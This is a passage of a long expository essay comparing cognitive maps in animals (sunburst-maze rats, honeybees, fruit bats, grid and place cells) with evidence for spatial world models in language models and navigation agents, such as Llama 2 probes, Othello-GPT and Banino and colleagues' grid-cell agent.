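One of Karkada and colleagues' own experiments suggests that the map in Llama 2 is more than a table of word counts. They deleted every count of two months occurring together, and the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. A lookup table of pairs would have had no entries for the deleted counts. The embeddings could fill the gaps because the time of year affects the counts of many words at once. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" the other way round.

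The work undermines the inference from a good probe score to anything specific to large models, such as reasoning about places. It is still unclear how much of Llama 2's 91% comes from word counts. Researchers could test this by training the same probe on count-based vectors for the same places and comparing the scores.

### Shea's exploitation condition

Philosophers have a related worry about *structural correspondences*, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among external things. For example, the distances between activation vectors might mirror the distances between cities. Such matches are very easy to find, so Nicholas Shea requires that the system exploit the correspondence, meaning that the match helps explain why the system succeeds at its task. The standard example is the place cell. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and in several models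 of route planning, the hippocampus uses those links to find a short path to a goal.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Shea's condition to language models in two parts. The first, *causal sensitivity*, requires that the internal relations affect later processing. If the shades of someone's neurons happened to match something in their surroundings, they would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to the shades. The second, *success relevance*, requires that the match help explain how the system succeeds at its task. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance match the distances among some asteroids, and might even affect what the frog does, but the match would not explain how the frog catches flies.

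Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues (2024) identified a vector that changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw" when added at certain layers. The same vector changed "China" to "Beijing", but it had no effect in 37% of cases. This result concerns the relation between a country and its capital, so it does not show that models are sensitive to distances between vectors.

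Success relevance is harder to establish, because it depends on what a model trained only on text is supposed to be doing. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone notices. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but would correctly predict what people write. Initial training rewards only the prediction, so a match with the statistics of text would explain the model's success, and the match with the world could be a by-product. Later training on human ratings rewards answers for what they mean, which gives the facts a more direct role. Williams takes seriously the possibility that such models represent the real world, but thinks researchers have to check each correspondence separately.

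Beckmann and Queloz are more willing to accept that models exploit their internal features. They cite a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively exploits the feature. The experiment shows that the feature plays a causal role, but it is less clear that this meets Shea's condition, which concerns success, because the edit made the model's answer false.

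Othello-GPT comes closer. Its training rewards legal moves, legality depends on the board, and its predictions follow the edited board. However, the edits changed the contents of squares, while a structural correspondence is about relations, such as B4 being next to C4. When Li and colleagues plotted the probe's vectors for all the squares, neighbours formed a rough grid. A more jumbled grid also appeared for the untrained network. They did not alter the trained network's grid to test whether its predictions got worse.

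The evidence for geography is thinner. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in a smaller Llama 2 model whose activity tracked release dates. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended "was written in 19", and fixing the neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted. This shows that an activation that tracks dates affects answers about dates. An equivalent test for places would change the model's internal coordinates for a city and check whether its answers about distances and directions change to match.

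### What these tests leave out

Othello-GPT only has to predict which moves the current board permits, not choose moves that lead to a particular position. Yuan and Søgaard came closest to testing a longer task when they had their models produce two moves in a row. After training on all the random games, error rates rose from under 0.1% to between 3% and 6%, and on championship games they were between 22% and 37%. Producing a legal second move requires only keeping track of the board, although Yuan and Søgaard present the task as a test of longer-term planning.

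The experiments did not change the environment either. The unreachable boards were new positions, but the squares and the rules for capturing discs stayed the same. To test whether a network can keep separate maps for separate settings, researchers have had to train it on variants of Othello with conflicting rules.

Gurnee and Tegmark's study gives no evidence that Llama 2 can work out new routes. With a good enough probe, a researcher could read off coordinates for Lyon and Vienna and subtract them to get the heading from one to the other. But the probe scores don't show that Llama 2 could do the subtraction itself, or could find another way to Vienna if the usual road were closed.

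## Novel shortcuts and detours

An animal passes the shortcut test if it takes an efficient route between two familiar places along a path it has never travelled, without being able to see, hear or smell anything at the goal from where it starts. *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps* (Miller, 2021) explains that success would be informative because the animal must hold both places in a single representation that preserves the distances between them, and must be able to work out the heading from one to the other wherever it is.

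*Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* also requires that the animal succeed on its first attempt, that the choice not be one that earned a reward before, and that simple path integration be unable to explain it. To keep out cues in one rat experiment it describes, the researchers put a ceiling over the maze, turned it to a random orientation before every trial, brought the rats in an opaque box, played white noise and washed the maze with vinegar and water.

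A detour is a route around a new obstacle on the usual path, and finding one can require less knowledge than finding a shortcut. As in the town with 16 corners, a graph is enough to find a detour but does not give the heading for a shortcut across open ground. Experimenters often test both abilities at once by blocking the learned route and opening several new ones.

### The sunburst maze

In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) made taking a shortcut part of the definition of expecting food at a place. In Tolman's earlier work, "the rat expects food at this place" had meant little more than that a hungry rat would run down the path it had learned. The three conceded that stimulus–response theorists could agree with this and merely use different words. Under the new definition, a rat expects food at a place if it takes the path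 that points straight there when its usual path is blocked and several others are open. They ran the experiment to find out whether any rats met this definition.

The team trained 56 female rats to cross a round table about 90 cm wide, enter a walled alley on the far side and follow a raised path to the food. The path turned left, then right, then right again. After four days, each rat had made the full journey five times. On the fifth day, the team blocked the alley, removed the food and the rest of the path, and set up 18 new paths radiating from the table. They counted only the 12 long paths because the room was too small to make the other six the same length. Path 6 ended about 10 cm from where the entrance to the food box had been.

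Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6, compared with the 8% expected by chance. Nine rats chose path 1, at the edge of the array, and only 9% chose either of the two paths closest to the one they had learned. Tolman and colleagues concluded that practice on one route leads some rats to take the shortest path to the goal when the practised route is blocked.

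However, the only light in the room came from a 5-watt lamp about 15 cm behind the food box, and it stayed there during the test. A rat could have chosen path 6 by running towards the light. Tolman and colleagues replied that rats had faced the lamp head-on at the end of the training route, whereas its light reached path 6 at an angle of 50°. If that difference didn't matter to the rats, paths 5 and 7, at 40° and 60°, should have been nearly as popular as path 6, but only five rats chose them. The team thought the rats used the lamp as a landmark to work out where they were. These arguments are reasonable, but moving the lamp would have been a more direct test.

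### Attempts to replicate it

Other researchers did move the lamp. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 13 studies containing 47 experiments, including the original. It classified each experiment by the type of path subjects chose most often, provided they chose it more often than chance would predict.

| Most common choice | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| A path next to the learned route | 32% |
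| No preference | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| A path with no remarkable features | 13% |
| An outermost path | 6% |
| A path towards or away from a cue such as a light | 6% |

Even the 17% is probably too high, because Duvelle and Grieves counted ties as shortcuts. One of the successes involved four blind rats. In another, the shortcut was also next to the learned route, and a second experiment in the same study did not reproduce the preference for the shortcut.

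The lamp, the most obvious flaw in the original design, probably does not explain the result. Rats in the later studies rarely ran towards a light. In one study, most of them chose paths next to the learned route even though these led directly away from the lamp and the food. People seem to rely on the light more. In *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies* (2022), participants in a virtual sunburst maze either followed the learned route or headed for the light. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (2018), Wilson and Wilson removed distinctive cues near the goal from their virtual maze, and participants did not choose the most direct corridor.

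Path integration does not fit the original result well either. It is imprecise, so some rats should have ended up on the two paths next to the shortcut. Five rats took those paths, fewer than the nine or so expected by chance. Duvelle and Grieves considered many other peculiarities of the experiment, such as the selectively bred rats and their 18 days of training in a different maze, but none of them explains the difference between the original result and the replications.

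The failures are weak evidence that the subjects had no map. When Wilson and Wilson asked participants to point to the goal after the virtual test, the group that had chosen the shortcut most often did no better than groups that had not chosen it. A rat in a maze that has changed shape may also be anxious, or more interested in exploring than in food.

In *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals*, Dudchenko and Grieves (2013) gave eight rats much more practice in a different apparatus, with 110 training runs through a series of four boxes joined by alleys. The researchers then blocked the usual route and opened three new ones. One led directly to the food, but the rats did not prefer it. They failed again after further training with platforms that were visible from one another. In a third experiment, with 11 new rats, only those that had already explored the shortcut without a reward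 took it. Dudchenko and Grieves concluded that rats have to learn a shortcut before they can use it, despite having neurons dedicated to location and direction. If so, finding a position code in a brain does not show that the animal can compute new routes from it.

### Bennett's three simpler explanations

The third experiment shows how easily a familiar route could pass for a new one. *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* lists this as one of three simpler explanations for shortcuts. The other two are path integration and that the animal recognises familiar landmarks from a new angle and heads towards them. Bennett argued that no claimed case of a novel shortcut had ruled out all three.

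Each explanation needs a different control. A complete record of the animal's movements can show whether a route is new. Carrying the animal to an unexpected starting point interferes with path integration, because the running total no longer gives the right way home. Ruling out landmarks requires knowing what the animal can perceive, which is especially hard outdoors.

Path integration can explain more than a direct run home if the animal stores the results. In *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, mice learned to travel from their home cage to one food site and later to a second. They then went from the second site to the first, although they had never practised that route or received a reward on it. A running total that gives only the way home could not produce this route, but a mouse that remembered the direction and distance from home to each site could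 combine them to work it out.

The researchers take this as evidence of a map, but Bouchekioua and Blaisdell (2021) argue in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map* that path integration and associative learning are enough to explain it. Their model relies on *higher-order* learning, in which an animal connects two things because each has been paired with a third. In their view, this can produce both novel shortcuts and novel detours without a map.

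The disagreement is partly about what counts as a map. *The internal maps of insects* argues that an insect whose stored vectors all start at the nest and use the same compass already has a geometric map, at least implicitly. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most investigators require a map to place several locations in one coordinate system, so that the animal can compute a path between any two. The review treats a set of vectors without a common frame as an intermediate case, a "vector map". If the essential feature of a map is that an animal can use it for new routes, then a set of vectors the animal can combine is a map, but a single running total is not.

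### The dispute over honeybees

In 1986, the biologist James Gould reported that honeybees flew novel shortcuts between two feeding sites. Duvelle and Grieves recount that several later studies could reproduce this only when prominent landmarks at one site were visible from the other. Randolf Menzel and Rüdiger Wehner were among Gould's critics, but Menzel later changed his mind, largely because of experiments that tracked flying bees by radar.

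*The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes the basic experiment. Researchers catch a bee as it leaves a feeder, carry it in a dark box to another place in the area it has explored, and release it. The bee first flies in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it from the feeder to the hive. It then searches before flying straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive. Neither the hive nor the feeder is visible from where the straight flight begins.

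In 2014, James Cheeseman, Menzel and colleagues tested whether these flights depended on the sun. Bees need to know the time of day to use the sun as a compass. The team anaesthetised some bees for six hours, which almost stopped their internal clocks. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Maps in Their Heads*, these bees first flew in the wrong direction but returned to the hive about as quickly and accurately as the others. If the whole flight had depended on the sun compass, they should have ended up too far east. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* adds that the skyline varied by no more than 2° and that there were no tall landmarks.

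This makes simple path integration an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had moved the bees and disturbed their compass. The case against landmarks is weaker, since Menzel's team thinks that features on the ground guided the bees home. Fred Dyer, who had repeated Gould's experiments, told Scientific American that the results were good evidence that the bees were not adding vectors based on the sun's position, but he was not yet convinced that bees use a cognitive map.

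Cheung and colleagues also replied in 2014 that an explanation without a map was still possible, and that the anaesthetic might not have affected the bees as assumed. Cheeseman's team answered that earlier research supported their assumptions, and that the alternative relied on data from walking insects.

In *The cognitive map debate in insects*, Dhein (2023) argues that the two sides largely agree on what "map" means. For both, an insect with a map would combine its memories into one representation of its surroundings and consult it when deciding where to go. Menzel's group thinks bees do this, whereas Wehner's group thinks the memories stay in separate systems for separate tasks and the nervous system combines only their outputs. An insect of the kind Wehner's group describes could choose a direction without representing where it is.

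Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built an artificial neural network later called Navinet. One part does path integration and others recognise landmarks. Each part outputs a direction, and the network combines these directions. Menzel's group accepts that Navinet has no cognitive map and can account for the flights the group tracked by radar in 2005. A later version also reproduced the results of the 2014 experiment. Menzel objects that Navinet's settings come from experiments on desert ants, and that a simple model need not correspond to a simpler mechanism in the brain. He thinks only evidence about neurons can settle the matter.

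*Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for something in between. Walking bumblebees stored several vectors from path integration in long-term memory and used them to head home from a familiar place. The team considers these abilities fundamental requirements for a map made of vectors. The experiments did not show that a bee can combine two stored vectors to find a route between two other places.

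### Fruit bats and mice

The best evidence for novel shortcuts in wild animals comes from Egyptian fruit bats. Harten and colleagues fitted GPS devices to 22 young bats before their first flight and recorded every foraging trip for several months, so they could check whether a bat had flown a route before. This had been the hardest condition to verify in earlier studies. As Miller describes, the bats often flew straight between two parts of their range along new routes. Many of these routes neither began nor ended at the roost, so the bats are unlikely to have found them just by keeping track of the distance and direction home. Bats released in completely new places also frequently flew straight home.

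The team also mapped the area's fruit trees and used drones to film what the bats could see. Miller still thinks the bats could have used landmarks visible from far away, but has little doubt that they have a detailed and flexible representation of their range. In a second study from 2020, Toledo and colleagues followed 172 wild fruit bats over four years and also found frequent shortcuts. Their records did not start with each bat's first flight, so they are weaker evidence that a particular route was new.

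*Mice learn multi-step routes by memorizing subgoal locations* (2021) found that good detours do not require a full map. Shamash and colleagues frightened mice in an arena where an obstacle blocked the direct path to a shelter. Within 20 minutes, the mice had learned to run straight to the obstacle's edge and from there to the shelter. When the researchers removed the obstacle, the mice kept running to where its edge had been, apparently because they had memorised that location during earlier runs to the shelter. The team concluded that neither repeated movements nor a general internal map explained the mice's routes.

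An animal that stores a few useful turning points can take efficient routes around an obstacle while knowing little else about the layout. To distinguish this strategy from using a map, experimenters have to change the environment again after the animal has learned the detour.

Rats can adapt to such changes in some settings. In an earlier experiment, Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues changed the connections between the rooms of a four-room maze, and the rats adjusted their routes. The rats' place cells had a distinct pattern of activity for each room, but these patterns did not encode the changes in connections. Information about which doors were open must have been elsewhere in the brain, or in a form that the recordings did not capture.

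### Excluding path integration in a network

An experimenter can come close to erasing specific information from a transformer while leaving everything else intact, which is not possible with a bee's memory of one flight. Baumgartner and colleagues erased the directions of all earlier moves, as described above, and compared three networks. All three used the small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and were trained on a million examples with new place names.

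The first network learned to continue random walks of 120 steps, a length chosen so that a walk would on average visit all 16 places. The second learned to find shortest routes. Its prompts contained a walk that visited every place exactly once, followed by a start and a goal. The third was a copy of the second, trained further on prompts with random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

| | Random-walk network | Shortest-path network | Shortest-path network with further training |
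|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on its own task | above 96% for next steps, after more than 30 steps | 100% | above 97% |
| On a 5×5 grid | 98.3% for next steps | 3.6% for routes from edge to edge | 78% for routes from edge to edge |
| Layers at which erasing past directions does harm | before layer 8 | all | all |

The loop test for the random-walk network is a small version of the shortcut test, although Baumgartner and colleagues don't describe it that way. In the shortest square loop, the prompt goes north, west and south through four places, then gives "east", and the network has to name the next place, which is the starting place. The walk has never taken that last step, and the names are random, so they don't reveal where the places are. But path integration is enough to find the answer. The first three moves add up to one step west, so a step east leads back to the start.

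A correct answer is therefore no better evidence of a map than a rat's straight run home. But when the team erased the directions at layer 8, the network still completed the loops, so its later layers could not have been adding up the earlier moves. They had to rely on the information stored with the place names, which the team left intact, and on the final direction.

The network may still have used path integration. The directions are the only information about how the places are arranged, so the earlier layers must have combined them in some way. A comparable animal would have used path integration to learn where things are, then found its way after losing track of its own movements. Again, the team does not make this comparison itself.

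Some of the team's other results suggest that the network stored a set of coordinates. The linear probe's score rose from 15% at layer 1 to 93% at layer 8. The probe found one direction for each axis of the grid, and the two directions were almost perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them was −0.04). In the last two layers, the places clustered by their affordances, the moves they permitted. For example, the four central places, where every move is legal, formed a single cluster.

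A running total of moves would not be enough to produce these groups. The prompt does not give the walk's starting position on the grid, so three steps east of the start could be any place in the easternmost column. To identify legal moves, the network also has to work out where the edges are. This may explain why its accuracy varied with the length of the walk. Accuracy was perfect after two or three steps, apparently because the network tended to reverse its last move, which is always legal. It fell to 71% at around 11 steps and recovered to above 96% after 30. The team interprets this as a switch from a simple rule to a map. The first 11 steps may also have covered too little of the grid for the network to locate its edges.

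The team also found part of the mechanism for updating position. They copied layer 1's output at a direction word in one prompt and inserted it at the same point in another prompt with a different place and direction. In 97.4% of trials, the network then produced the name of the neighbour in the copied direction from the second prompt's place. Layer 1 therefore produces something like a general instruction, such as "move one step east", that works from any place. The team could not explain how the middle layers turn these instructions into coordinates.

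### Shortest routes without a stable map

Judged only by behaviour, the two shortest-path networks are better candidates for taking novel shortcuts. A walk that visits all 16 places once uses 15 of the grid's 24 streets, so a shortest route may use some of the other nine. The route can start anywhere, which is a little like releasing a bee at an unexpected location. Yet the team thinks these two networks have no stable map.

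On an open grid, the shortest route depends only on how far the goal is from the start in each direction. A network can calculate these distances by adding up the moves between the two places in the walk. A transformer can reread the whole walk whenever it has to answer, so it can do a fresh calculation for each route, whereas animals presumably have no such perfect record of their journeys. A network that finds a novel route from an unexpected starting point may therefore still be using path integration.

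The network with no further training also found none of the routes when the walk in the prompt was any length other than 16. It had nearly the same representation for places that mirrored each other across the grid's horizontal midline, which the team attributes to the symmetry of the training walks.

Baumgartner and colleagues infer that exploration leads to a map and that training on goals leads to continuous path integration. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they erased directions while the random-walk network had to complete loops but the other two had to find shortest routes. Finding a route may require going back to the directions, however the network was trained. Giving all three networks the same task would help separate these explanations.

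The random-walk network also never had to choose a route to a goal. On the 5×5 grid, for instance, it was scored on predicting a legal next step. A direction chosen at random there would be legal more than 80% of the time, though the network also had to name the next place. So the evidence of a map is strongest for a network that has not been shown to plan with it, and weaker for the two that can plan.

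### The limits of a 16-place grid

Every training grid had the same layout, and only the names changed. The networks could learn that layout during training and use the prompt only to work out where each name belonged, whereas a rat in a new maze has to learn the layout too. The random-walk network's success on a 5×5 grid suggests that it had learned more than a fixed list of 16 positions, although that grid follows the same rules as the training grids.

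The small size also makes a lookup table more plausible. Only 552 walks visit each place on a 4×4 grid exactly once. With 240 pairs of start and goal, there are 132,480 different problems if names are ignored, far fewer than the million training examples. The team kept some walks out of training, so the network did not get its perfect score simply by memorising complete problems. But it could still have calculated the direction and distance from start to goal and then looked up a route, since only 48 combinations of direction and distance are possible on the grid.

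Crossing a 5×5 grid from edge to edge takes four steps in one direction, which is not among those 48. The shortest-path network failed on almost all of these routes, as expected if it had such a table. The version with further training did much better, so it could not have relied on a table alone. But its accuracy was only 28.6% on routes of seven or eight steps, which are longer than any on the training grid.

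The experiment's main limitation is that the grids had no blocked streets, so it did not test detours. On an open grid, a network with coordinates can reach any goal by moving closer to it at every step, without knowing which streets are missing. A better test would train a network on random walks through grids that each have different streets missing, then ask it for shortest routes. Erasing the past directions at layer 8 would then show whether the network had stored enough of the layout to plan routes around the missing streets.

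## Vector coding of direction and distance

The vector criterion tests directly for the heading that a shortcut across open ground requires. A system meets it if it can produce the displacement between two places it remembers, including places it has never travelled between. With s for the start and g for the goal, the displacement is

d = g − s

Suppose a rat has found water at A = (2, 5) and food at B = (6, 2), measured in metres east and north from the corner of a field. The displacement from A to B is (6 − 2, 2 − 5) = (4, −3), or four metres east and three metres south. Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres. The rat does not need to have walked from A to B, because the calculation uses only the two positions.

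A homing vector on its own does not meet the criterion. If a rat walks from its nest at (0, 0) to A at (2, 5), a running total of its movements gives it the vector home, (−2, −5), but not the vector to B. A rat that had also stored the vector from the nest to B, (6, 2), could add the two to get the vector from A to B, (4, −3), which would meet the criterion.

*Using Grid Cells for Navigation* (Bush, Barry and colleagues, 2015) treats vector navigation as the inverse of path integration, because vector navigation starts from two positions and finds the movement that joins them.

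A list of displacements could give the same results as this calculation. For ten places it would need 90 entries, one for each ordered pair. But an animal that filled in the list by travelling would have no entry for two places it had never travelled between, so a test should use those pairs to distinguish the list from the calculation.

### Neurons tuned to walls, objects and goals

Several kinds of neuron respond to a combination of direction and distance, including some that respond to walls. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* distinguishes border cells, which fire right beside a boundary, from boundary vector cells, which fire at a particular distance and direction from one. For example, a boundary vector cell might fire wherever there is a wall 20 cm to the north. Colin Lever's team reported boundary vector cells in 2009 in the subiculum,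 a region next to the hippocampus. Lever (2026) gives a personal account of the discovery in *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum*.

A cell that responds to the distance from a wall should fire in a second place when a second wall is added. Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues (2014), in *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum*, tested this by inserting an upright barrier into a walled enclosure. Most of the cells that fired near the perimeter gained a second firing field, as the boundary vector cell model had predicted. The cells also typically responded to the edge of a drop much as they did to a wall.

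Object-vector cells respond similarly to separate objects. *Object-vector coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* (2019) reported them in the region that contains grid cells. According to *Visual stimulus features that elicit activity in object-vector cells*, they are about as numerous there as grid cells and fire regardless of an object's shape, colour or familiarity. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* adds that a cell's preferred direction can rotate when the animal moves to another environment, but its preferred distance stays the same.

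These cells show that the brain can represent a displacement, but they are weak evidence for the criterion. The vector runs from the animal's current position, usually to something it can perceive, so the direction and distance could come directly from the senses. Lever also describes vector trace cells, which are boundary vector cells with a memory component. Neurons that point to a goal the animal has to remember would be better evidence.

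In *Vectorial representation of spatial goals in the hippocampus of bats*, Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues (2017) looked for such neurons in three Egyptian fruit bats. The bats flew winding paths around a room about six metres long and landed at a single site, where they could eat and rest. Of 309 hippocampal neurons, 58 responded to the angle between the bat's heading and the direction of the landing site. Some fired most when the site was straight ahead, others when it was to the side or behind. The team repeated the analysis treating every other location in the room as the goal, and found that the neurons were sharply tuned only to the actual landing site.

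In a second experiment, an opaque curtain hid the goal from sight, smell and echolocation. The team analyzed only the moments when the bats could not see the goal, and 43 of 158 neurons still responded to its direction. After the team moved the goal to the middle of the room, 27 of the 43 stopped responding to its old location. This is good evidence that the signal depends on memory and on the goal's location.

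The evidence for distance is less clear. Forty-nine of the 309 neurons responded to the distance left to fly. Most of these were tuned to the last two metres, where they may have been signalling that a reward was close, but almost half were tuned to longer distances, up to ten metres. The 49 neurons mostly tracked the length of the path the bat was going to fly. This equals the length of g − s only if the bat flies straight, and in this room it rarely did. A smaller group tracked the straight-line distance, and these neurons often tracked direction too, which together make a full vector.

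### Choosing when no path points at the goal

Animals usually head straight for a goal when they can, so it is difficult to tell whether a neuron is tuned to the direction of the goal or the direction of travel. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, separated the two using a maze of many hexagonal platforms that they could raise and lower. The rat waited on one platform until two neighbouring platforms rose, then stepped onto one of them. Often neither led directly towards the goal. While it waited, the rat turned to look in all directions, so the researchers could record each neuron's activity at every heading.

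Of 456 place cells in five rats, 142 had a preferred heading that changed systematically with the rat's location. On a plan of the maze, arrows showing each cell's preferred headings converged on one point, which Ormond and O'Keefe call a convergence sink. The sinks lay all over the maze and beyond it, but in four of the five rats they were densest around the goal. When the goal moved, the sinks gathered around its new location. The places where the cells fired shifted only slightly, which suggests that the codes for the rat's location and for the goal's direction are at least partly separate.

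The cells' combined firing was highest when the rat faced the goal and fell the further it turned away. A rat could therefore solve the task by comparing the combined firing for the directions of the two platforms and stepping in the direction with more firing. Firing in the goal direction was also weaker before wrong choices than before correct ones, even in the seconds before the platforms began to rise.

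Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, found a related signal on a much shorter timescale. Between 6 and 12 times a second, activity sweeps through the place cells, from those for the rat's current location or just behind it to those for places farther away. Across 137,651 sweeps in five rats, the sweeps tended to run towards the remembered goal, whichever way the rat was facing or moving, and this tendency was stronger before correct choices. The recordings appear to be Ormond and O'Keefe's, so this is more a second analysis of the same animals than an independent confirmation. The team also found sweeps towards the goal in data from a different maze, but there the rats mostly moved towards the goal, which makes it harder to separate the direction of the goal from the direction of movement.

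In these experiments, the animals had one goal at a time and plenty of practice at reaching it. The results show that the hippocampus encodes the direction from wherever the animal is to its current goal, but not that the animal could work out the displacement from one place to another if it had never travelled between them. The link to behaviour is also only a correlation, since neither Sarel's team nor Ormond and O'Keefe altered the neurons' activity to see whether the animal would go somewhere else.

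### How grid cells could yield a vector

Place cells are not well suited to calculating a vector. An animal could compare its current place-cell activity with the activity it remembers from the goal and move to make the two more alike. But once the goal is farther away than the width of the largest place field, the two patterns do not overlap, so the comparison gives no direction. Bush and colleagues point out that the arrangement of place fields also differs between environments, so the animal would have to relearn the relationship between cells and distances in each one.

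Grid cells avoid both problems. They are grouped into modules, and the cells in a module share the same spacing between firing fields, called the grid's scale. As an animal moves in a straight line, a module's activity repeats each time the animal covers a distance equal to the scale. One module alone therefore can't distinguish between distances to a goal that differ by a multiple of its scale. Several modules with different scales can resolve this ambiguity.

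Bush and colleagues work through an example with scales of 50, 30 and 20 cm and a goal 75 cm away:

| Scale of module | Shift in activity between start and goal | Distances that would produce this shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | half a cycle | 25, **75**, 125, 175 cm … |
| 30 cm | half a cycle | 15, 45, **75**, 105 cm … |
| 20 cm | three-quarters of a cycle | 15, 35, 55, **75** cm … |

The only distance on all three lists is 75 cm, and the next one that would fit is 375 cm. The general rule is that

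d = scale × (shift + a whole number)

must hold for every module at once, with the shift written as a fraction of a cycle. Here, 75 = 50 × 1.5 = 30 × 2.5 = 20 × 3.75. In two dimensions, the brain would do the same calculation along two axes of the grid. Only the difference between the two patterns matters, so the method works for any start and goal. It satisfies the criterion for places the animal has never travelled between, provided it can call up the grid pattern for each.

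Bush and colleagues describe several circuits that could do this. In some, extra neurons respond to particular combinations of shifts. These circuits are fast but need many additional connections. In another, the grid cells simulate movement from the current position until their activity matches the pattern for the goal. This would take longer for distant goals, which fits reports that people's response times increase with the length of a path they imagine.

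The calculation depends on an evenly spaced grid, and walls can distort or break up the pattern. Experience seems to help, because grid patterns in two connected enclosures start out separate and become consistent as the animal moves between them. Bush and colleagues left open whether animals need the medial entorhinal cortex for vector navigation.

Even a perfect vector gives only the straight-line direction and distance to the goal. In the field with the water at (2, 5) and the food at (6, 2), suppose a wall runs due north from the southern edge at (4, 0) to (4, 8). The vector (4, −3) leads the rat from the water into the wall. The shortest way round is 3.6 metres to the end of the wall and 6.3 metres from there to the food, a total of 9.9 metres. The rat is farther from the food at the end of the wall than when it started, so a rat that moved only to reduce its straight-line distance to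 the food would never reach it. A rat choosing platforms by how well they line up with the goal could get stuck in the same way. Path distance would be more useful here, and Sarel and colleagues suggest that it might suit bats that fly through connected caves for this reason.

### An agent built around grid-like units

The best-known test of the grid-cell theory in an artificial system is *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018). Banino and colleagues first trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, to do path integration. The network received the speed and turning of a simulated rat in an arena 2.2 metres square and had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. After 15 seconds of movement, its average error was 16 cm, compared with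 91 cm for an untrained network.

In one layer of the trained network, 129 of the 512 units were active at places arranged in a hexagonal pattern, like grid cells. Their scales clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, so the network had the multiple scales that Bush and colleagues' calculation requires. The team found similar proportions of these units in 100 repeat runs, but found none when they trained the network without randomly silencing half the layer at each step. Researchers disagree about why such units arise.

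The team then connected this network to a second one that controlled an agent, a program that moves through a simulated environment and earns points for reaching a goal. The controller received the grid layer's current activity and a copy of the layer's activity from when the agent last reached the goal. In effect, the designers supplied codes for both s and g, and the controller only had to learn to compare them.

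It did learn this, and the clearest evidence comes from an intervention. When the team replaced the stored goal code with the code for a random location in the arena, the agent went directly to that location and circled it, although nothing was there. The criterion requires this behavior of a system that works from the codes for two places. None of the animal studies above included an equivalent test. An agent trained without the goal code averaged 123 points per episode, compared with 289 for the full agent and 112 for a standard agent with no spatial codes.

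The team could also decode the distance and direction to the goal from the controller. When the decoded values were less accurate, the agent's later movements tended to be less accurate too, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

Banino and colleagues silenced parts of the goal code to test whether the grid-like units mattered more than the others. The agent averaged 126 points with the most grid-like quarter of the units silenced, 153 with a random quarter silenced, and 152 when the silenced units had patchy activity that was not grid-like. The team thinks the difference is fairly small because they had to train these agents with parts of the goal code missing, so the agents could learn to compensate. The grid-like units seem to contribute more than the others, but the agent does not depend on them exclusively.

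### Shortcuts through opened doors

Banino and colleagues compared their agent with the standard agent and with one that received accurate place-cell and head-direction codes for its position and the goal instead of grid codes. In two of the environments, they also tested a professional video-game player, who had ten practice episodes. The table gives the average points per episode they reported. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because episodes in the larger maze lasted more than twice as long.

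| Environment | Grid-cell agent | Place-cell agent | Standard agent | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with several rooms | 347 | 259 | 137 | 261 |
| Maze whose doors open and close at random | 284 | 91 | 49 | 241 |
| Larger version of the maze with doors | 367 | 176 | 219 | not tested |
| Straightened sunburst maze | 124 | 61 | 60 | not tested |

The last row is a version of the Tolman team's shortcut test. Five parallel corridors ran between the start and the goal. Only the one farthest to the side was open until the agent first reached the goal, and then all five opened. Without further training during the test, the grid-cell agent mostly switched to the corridors that led straight to the goal, while the other two agents did not do so reliably.

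A second maze was a stricter test of whether agents could use a new route, because the corridor with the shortest route stayed closed at both ends throughout training. The agents could never enter it or see inside. When the doors opened, the grid-cell agent went through, while the place-cell agent kept to the longer route it had learned. The two had scored about equally before the doors opened, so the difference was specific to the new route.

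This is in some ways stronger evidence than a rat's shortcut. The researchers know everything the agent has experienced. They also teleported it back to a starting point after each success, so keeping a running total of its movements from the goal would not have helped unless it could work out its new location. Unlike rats in a sunburst maze, however, the agent had trained for up to a billion steps in mazes where doors opened and closed, and it may have learned there to try open doors.

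The agent also got around walls, which it could not have done using a vector alone. Banino and colleagues conclude that it combined vectors with a separate way of avoiding barriers. The walls were visible as it approached, so it may not have needed any record of the layout to get around them. In the larger maze, its estimate of each position's value closely followed the straight-line distance to the goal, despite the rooms and doors. This suggests it represented the direction of the goal and dealt with obstacles as it met them.

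### A transformer that finds the angle to the goal

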